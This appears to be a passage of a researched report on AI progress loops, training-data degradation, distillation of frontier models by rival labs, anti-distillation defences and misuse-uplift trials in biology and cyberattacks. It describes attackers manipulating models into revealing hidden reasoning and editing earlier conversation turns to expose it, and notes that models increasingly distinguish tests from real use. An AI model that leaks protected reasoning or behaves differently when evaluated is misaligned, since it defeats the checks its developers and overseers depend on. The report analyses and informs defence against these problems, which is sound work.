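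The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the full reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

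For overall progress to double, AI must help researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which make the same computing power go further. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
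2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the increase must be the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first. To keep up the faster pace, AI's help has to go on growing, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelve times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

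Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit AI deserves. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, doubling the pace through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute, because their extra ideas are worth little until someone tests them. When Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

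The objection bears more on policy than on whether the loop exists. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is part of the loop. But a regulator could then weaken the loop by restricting research compute, which is the policy that Tadepalli's argument supports.

It is not known whether the loop gain is above 1. Each improvement makes AI a better research assistant, but each discovery leaves harder problems behind, and the gain depends on which effect is larger. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

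This loop can run without public deployment, because a company's own staff can use a model that nobody else has. It may therefore be hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. When he includes the company's internal models, he sees steady acceleration. A pause on general release, like the one Anthropic began in November 2026, does not by itself interrupt the loop, though over time it could reduce the revenue that pays for the chips.

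The research loop weakens the case for attributing progress to usage data, but it doesn't show that the data is worthless. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. A similar measure for usage data would do much to settle premise 2.

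### How deployment can spoil the data

Deployment can also make training data worse. If it degrades the data enough, the elasticity of capability with respect to data becomes negative, and so does G, which creates a negative feedback loop that slows progress. If this elasticity is −0.1 instead of 0.1 in the worked example, the loop reduces the 10% gain to 8.7%.

The best-known mechanism is model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a phrase appears once in 10,000 sentences of human writing. A model may produce it slightly less often, and a sample of the model's writing may not contain it at all. The next model, trained on that sample, won't learn the phrase. Over several generations, unusual material disappears and errors build up.

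Whether this happens depends on what else is in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system in which each round adds m new examples from people and k from the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. They tracked bias, such as a tendency to label female doctors as nurses. If training adds no more than a small amount of bias, δ, to what is in the data, the total amplification can never exceed

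((m + k) / m) × δ.

With equal numbers of human and machine-made examples, the limit is 2δ, however many rounds there are. With nine machine-made examples for every human one, it is 10δ. If people stop contributing, m falls to zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

The way a model chooses its answers also affects how much bias builds up when its outputs become training data. If a set of photographs has two nurses for every doctor and nothing in the pictures tells them apart, a model that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain a larger share of nurses. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time gets many pictures wrong but preserves the proportions. In experiments with text, Taori and Hashimoto found that toxicity and repetition grew over successive rounds, but much less when the model sampled its words in this way than when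 it searched for the most probable sentence.

They also found that retraining could make an image classifier more accurate and more biased at the same time. A developer that checks only accuracy would conclude that its data was improving.

Their guarantee requires a steady supply of new human material, and deployment may reduce that supply. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economic study, cites research by Rio-Chanona and colleagues finding that ChatGPT's arrival reduced what people wrote on sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Questions that once got public answers, which anyone could read and correct, may now go to a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot keeps the record private, so other developers lose access to that data. This could strengthen the data loop for the largest companies while slowing progress elsewhere.

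*Generative AI and Data Quality* models the whole process. Firms choose between AI and human labour, and their choices produce the data that later AI learns from. AI can draw on the full historical record, which is an advantage, but this also means it tends to repeat existing patterns and reveal less that is new. The results depend on how the data AI produces compares in quality with the data people produce. If AI's data is much better, as when the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself, wider use improves the data, which encourages still wider use. If it is much worse, wider use makes the data worse and eventually makes AI less attractive.

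The study estimates from published experiments that the new data from today's generative AI has 8% of the quality of human data. In a simulation that begins with a sharp fall in the cost of AI, AI first takes over all production. The data then deteriorates, people return to some of the work, and AI's share settles at about 70%.

The 8% figure is probably too low for current practice. It relies on 2023 experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained models on AI-generated material to see what would go wrong. Developers have good reason to filter such material, and for code and mathematics they can keep only the answers that pass a test. The success of synthetic data in reasoning models and computer-use agents is hard to reconcile with such a low figure, at least where someone can check the output. The estimate may be more accurate for essays, advice and other writing that has no such test.

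Retraining on users' behaviour can also go wrong without any machine-generated text in the data. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the AI and its users want the same thing. The users adapt to the AI, their prompts reveal only part of what they intend, and the developer retrains on their behaviour without deliberately trying alternatives. In every version of the problem, the system has some chance of settling on a result worse than the best available. In some versions, it ends up worse than it started.

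Suppose a chatbot is bad at making timetables. After a few attempts, its users stop asking for them, or ask for a simple list instead. The logs then contain few requests for timetables and many satisfied users of lists, so the next version learns to write better lists. To find out what it is missing, the developer would have to try something its data does not support, such as offering timetables to some users again, and accept that many of them would get worse answers at first.

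## How rival developers train on a deployed model's outputs

Usage data goes to the company that runs a model, but anyone who can send the model prompts can keep its replies. In a process called distillation, a rival developer collects these replies in bulk and trains its own model on them. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compares this to a restaurant owner working out a competitor's prized dish by ordering it hundreds of times.

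The argument for caution can also rest on distillation, a second route from deployment to misuse. A company offers a strong model to the public, and a rival trains its own model on the outputs and publishes the weights for anyone to download, perhaps with weaker safeguards. This route does not depend on premise 2, because even if the original model never improved, deploying it would have helped make similar abilities available to people its developer would have turned away.

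The data loop and distillation also depend on different customers. Paid interfaces contribute little to the data loop, but they suit distillation well because a program can send them prompts continuously.

### How distillation works

In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible outputs. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough for outsiders to do this. Outsiders train the student on the teacher's text instead.

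Rival developers start with prompts that cover the skill they want, such as repairing faulty programs. They save the deployed model's replies, discard the bad ones and train their own model to predict the rest, token by token. They can also use the deployed model to generate training tasks or to grade their own model's attempts, with the grades serving as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Much of this is ordinary practice. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a distilled model can outperform the one it was distilled from. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

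The most valuable output is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers. The leading US companies now show users a summary of these traces at most. Anthropic tested how much full traces help a distiller, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Students generally did better after training on exact traces, and the advantage remained after further reinforcement learning.

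Distillation is cheaper than independent development because the rival pays for a model's answers instead of the research behind them, which includes failed experiments and the work of finding out which data and training methods produce a skill. Interconnects also describes it as a shortcut to more computing power. A developer can pay for access to someone else's model as it goes, instead of committing a large sum to a cluster of chips. This matters most to Chinese companies, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy.

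Distillation has limits as well. Training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and finding out why is a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a teacher's answers can't replace them. So a company that distils still needs chips and skilled engineers to build a leading model.

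### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in violation of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding, tool use and other skills that agents need. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and also used Claude as a grader.

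Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If that is typical, a rival can start learning from a new model almost as soon as the public can use it.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

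Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and it had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of them to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, as Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*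 (2026).

The US government made the broadest accusation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

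The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Of the listed models, only some from the GPT-4 family were available in time for the original R1. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, which may account for part of the list, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list is poor evidence about how it made the original R1, which drew worldwide attention.

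China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but his article contains no reply from the company.

The accusers compete commercially with the companies they accuse, several of which offer similar models at much lower prices. They also have a political interest. Anthropic used its February statement to argue for export controls on chips, saying that people wrongly take the progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that the controls don't work. Just Security points out that OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee corroborates the pattern Anthropic described, but OpenAI has the same interests. Outsiders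 can't check the account records behind either company's claims. The claim that Chinese companies distil American models is plausible, since developers everywhere use the technique, but claims about how much they gained need more support.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Distillation affects misuse by the public mainly when a rival releases the distilled model's weights, because criminals can then download the model. A rival that keeps the model private could still use it to cause harm, and Anthropic worries that governments will use distilled models this way.

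The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had beaten its score in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

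Other estimates are slightly longer than Raschka's for Kimi. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, cites a figure of about four months from Epoch AI and calculates 4.4 months itself from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The length that proprietary models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they manage tasks

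2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models do. Mozilla finds that the figure for open-weight models doubles faster, about every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in less than a year, though the arrival of one strong proprietary model could open it again.

These measures could understate the gap. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks also makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

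The risk of misuse depends less on how far open-weight models trail frontier models than on whether they are good enough for a particular harmful task. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Once people can download a model that does such work, it remains available even as frontier models improve.

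### How much distillation explains

The best independent estimate of the effect is Nathan Lambert's in Interconnects, based on Anthropic's February figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 totaled 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would have been reasonable. The two companies therefore had enough material to improve their post-training noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference to its next model.

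Lambert concluded that distillation was useful but not "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese laboratories could do after post-training. He also doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months. The US agencies, by contrast, consider it the core of the companies' strategy. The campaigns have probably grown since February, and Lambert accepted that the companies might have made many more requests than Anthropic tracked. But the agencies base their case on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show the companies' effort but don't establish how much distillation improved their models.

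The history of the gap gives some support to Lambert. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro came in November 2026. The campaigns the agencies describe had not yet begun, so a well-funded developer could evidently come within a few months of the frontier without them. However, the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months ahead of the best American one, even though Chinese companies have more trouble getting chips. Distillation could be part of the reason, but China also has more companies competing to publish strong open-weight models.

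The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was public by 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had less than eight weeks to collect the data, train on it and test the result. That is possible, but it is more plausible if Moonshot used the data for post-training in a few skills than for building the whole model.

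Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, so it adds less to progress at the frontier than to the number of companies near it. It may also slow the leaders through the financial loop. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the worry that capable open models at a fraction of the price would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. Those laboratories would then have less to spend on chips. That would be a negative feedback loop for capability at the frontier, though people would have more strong models to download and alter.

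### What happens to the safeguards

A student model can copy its teacher's abilities without copying its safeguards. Filters and account monitoring are separate from the teacher model, so they don't appear in its answers. Refusals do, but a rival that wants coding skill has little reason to send requests the teacher would refuse, and will probably discard any refusals it gets. The student then learns to code but gets little training in refusing requests.

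The student's developer can add its own safeguards. Anthropic predicted in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original protections. In October, it said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". It cited Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, which it said had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Neither statement compares how often distilled models and their teachers help with dangerous requests, which is the measurement needed to support this part of the argument. There is also at least one exception to the pattern Anthropic describes, since Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

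Publishing a model's weights is a separate problem, because it makes safeguards easier to remove whether or not the developer used distillation. If every company stopped distilling, developers would still release open-weight models, but later or with weaker abilities in some areas. Distillation therefore affects when dangerous capabilities become freely available more than whether they do.

### Countermeasures

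The companies could stop most distillation by withdrawing their best models from public use, but they have tried to keep the models available and make copying them harder. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, pay more for it and work more slowly. Ordinary customers need good answers but seldom the full reasoning trace, so a company can protect the traces and still sell the answers.

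Anthropic's programming interface sends Claude's reasoning to a customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers had altered earlier parts of conversations to expose the reasoning, so the interface now checks that the earlier conversation has not changed. If it has, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue without the old reasoning. The check first covered accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and now covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2.

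Anthropic also uses classifiers, models that detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. It tightens limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged them for blocked requests. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the reasoning tokens that distillers collect by about 90 to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). This figure excludes final answers and any extraction that Anthropic can't detect.

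A 99% cut in harvested reasoning would not make a distilled model 99% worse. In Anthropic's test, a student that had only summaries scored within nine points of one that had full traces. Anthropic would also have to publish the student's pre-distillation score to show what share of the gain was lost. Diminishing returns, which weaken the data loop, also reduce the harm to a distiller from losing data. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1 from the discussion of scaling laws, losing 90% of its data would raise a developer's error by 26%, and losing 99% would raise it by 58%. A real distiller has other data, so its error would rise less.

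OpenAI has published results from tests in which automated attackers, adapting to its defences, tried to extract a model's reasoning. Between GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the success rate fell from 54% to 0.2% for reasoning from an earlier request and from 22.9% to 0.9% for the current request, according to webindia123. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But distillers can make many attempts, so a 0.9% success rate stops them only if they also lose money or accounts when they fail.

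In February, Interconnects said that fully restricting distillation was almost impossible when companies offer access through so many channels, and expected limits on chip sales to have more effect. The figures from October and November suggest that companies can protect reasoning traces better than Interconnects expected, though final answers remain open to anyone who pays. It is too early to see any effect on the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro little more than two months after the cut-off date for Anthropic's new rule, so it may have collected much of its training data before the rule applied. A wider gap for models trained in 2027 would be some evidence that the defences work and that distillation had mattered.

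The defences also cause problems for legitimate customers. Some developers have had to rewrite software that shortens long conversations by editing earlier messages. Anthropic says its classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake, but that could still mean hundreds of errors for a customer that sends a million requests. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

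Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. It warns that they can move to a less protected model, so one company's defences may achieve little if its competitors do nothing. Each competitor has a financial reason to leave the blocking to others, because distillers are paying customers.

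## How better models make misuse easier

The data loop and distillation both put stronger models within reach of more people. This increases the danger only if more capable models make harm easier to cause (premise 3). In biology, researchers have tested this by giving some people a model and others only the internet. For cyberattacks and fraud, much of the evidence comes from AI companies' accounts of people they caught misusing their models.

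### The parts of the misuse barrier

Serious misuse takes knowledge, skill, time, materials and sometimes money, as well as a person willing to go through with it. Models help most with knowledge that people have written down, and less with what a biologist learns by watching a colleague, such as how a healthy dish of cells looks. Whether a model can replace skill depends on the setting. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but in most laboratories a person still has to do the work by hand.

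Models save time in both settings, and they save money mainly by replacing paid workers. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing power it would take to run fraud and disinformation campaigns modelled on real ones, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the upper estimates. Puri accepts that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign to succeed.

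A model can help someone buy materials, though it can't supply them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer who used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and draft letters for goods bound for Russia. The buyer's briefings explained how to route the goods through a third country to get round European trade controls.

Willingness is the hardest part to assess. A model doesn't give anyone a motive, but it may draw in people with weak motives by making an attempt easier. It can also replace accomplices, who might go to the police or refuse to help. Models sometimes refuse too. The operator of a pro-Russian propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

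Someone who fails at any necessary stage fails altogether, so the effect of a model depends on the barriers it leaves in place. Suppose a plan has four stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each of the first three and a 5% chance of getting through the last. The chance of completing the plan is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6%.

If a model raises the first three chances to 90% and leaves the last unchanged, the overall chance of success becomes almost six times as high, but is still only about 3.6%. If the last stage requires a material the person cannot get, the model makes no difference. But such an increase in a small chance is serious when thousands of people might try, or one success could kill a great many people.

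### How researchers measure uplift

If a share p of people in a trial succeed with the model and a share q of the comparison group succeed without it, two common measures of uplift are

risk ratio = p / q

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

In both cases, 1 means no uplift. The two are close when success is rare, and the odds ratio moves further from 1 as success becomes more common.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. The main biology trials compare people using AI with people who can use the internet but not AI. This is a good way to measure the effect of AI as a whole, but it overstates the effect of one company's new release, because someone without that release could use an older model or download an open-weight one.

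A trial's results also depend on who takes part. A novice has more to learn from a model than an expert does, but an expert is better at noticing the model's mistakes. Volunteers in trials work on harmless substitutes rather than weapons, with supplies provided and no need to hide from the police. This makes their work easier than an attacker's, though a determined attacker might keep trying for much longer than a trial lasts.

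### Biology in the laboratory and on paper

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

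Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

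The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The secondary results suggest that models may have provided a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

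They also combined all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial. It suggests that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift in work done at a computer. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, or to about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

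On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them. Experts who had the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question, but no AI, scored 22.2%. Models helped novices on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They did not help on the eighth, where everyone had the scientific paper that the task was based on, so some of the uplift on the other seven may have come from finding the right information.

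Anthropic has run a trial that is closer to a real threat, though participants only wrote plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of its 2025 models as notable and say it contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the result.

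The laboratory and computer studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference. Safeguards don't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues left them on and still found more uplift. Almost 90% of their participants who used models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, although people may not mention every refusal.

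A better explanation is that the two settings define success differently. A written test requires only an answer, which a model can produce alone. Models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, people also have to act on the answer. Both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to do something with your hands.

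Novices also struggled to recognise mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with access to models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The two sets of results are also closer than the headlines suggest. The lower end of the range that Zhang and colleagues report is equivalent to a risk ratio of about 2.4 if novices start at 5% accuracy, and the upper end of the range for the combined laboratory estimate is 2.62. The studies measured different things, so this overlap doesn't mean the effects are equal, but both sets of results would be consistent with a moderate benefit in the laboratory and a large one on paper.

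Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. They point to newer, specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in DNA sequences and laboratory instructions. People may also learn to use models more effectively. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so practice may matter less than better answers from the models.

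The most direct test of whether progress in AI has lowered this barrier would be to repeat the trial with current models and more participants. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### How developers classify biological risk

Developers can't wait for such a trial each time they release a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

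Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic defines them as follows:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
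- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model meets it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident that any model does. It therefore uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, limits who can get exemptions, rewards people who report weaknesses, and protects the model's weights from theft. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

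Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it produced few new ideas, overstated what its designs could do and sometimes presented guesses as figures. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors.

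Another exercise is more concerning. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored only slightly higher than the others, and the graders could not reliably tell which were which. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise measured how far AI narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists, not how much it helped either group.

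The decision on CB-2 is getting harder. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called this decision much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that the decision rests mostly on exercises with human participants. These exercises are slow and small, and experts can disagree completely about the same model, as the chemists' ratings show.

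In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

The thresholds describe what a model can do, not what the public can do with it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. The same model can therefore lower the barrier much more for some users than for others.

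That line is hard to draw in real cases. The threat report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, though Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. In one case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent weeks planning work on a dangerous form of bird flu. Classifiers on stronger models confined this work to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic believes gave limited and mostly clerical help.

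In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Its stated aim was to understand how to weaken such a virus, so the classifiers did not intervene. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were professionals whose work had both medical and military uses. Anthropic concludes that it also needs to verify who its users are.

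### Cyberattacks and fraud

Anthropic defines uplift in cyberattacks as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth. Its investigators have no comparison group, so they look at what an attacker did with Claude and estimate what the attacker could have done without it. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

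Some of the clearest evidence that AI speeds up attacks comes from criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts, so these cases show AI speeding up criminals who were already capable.

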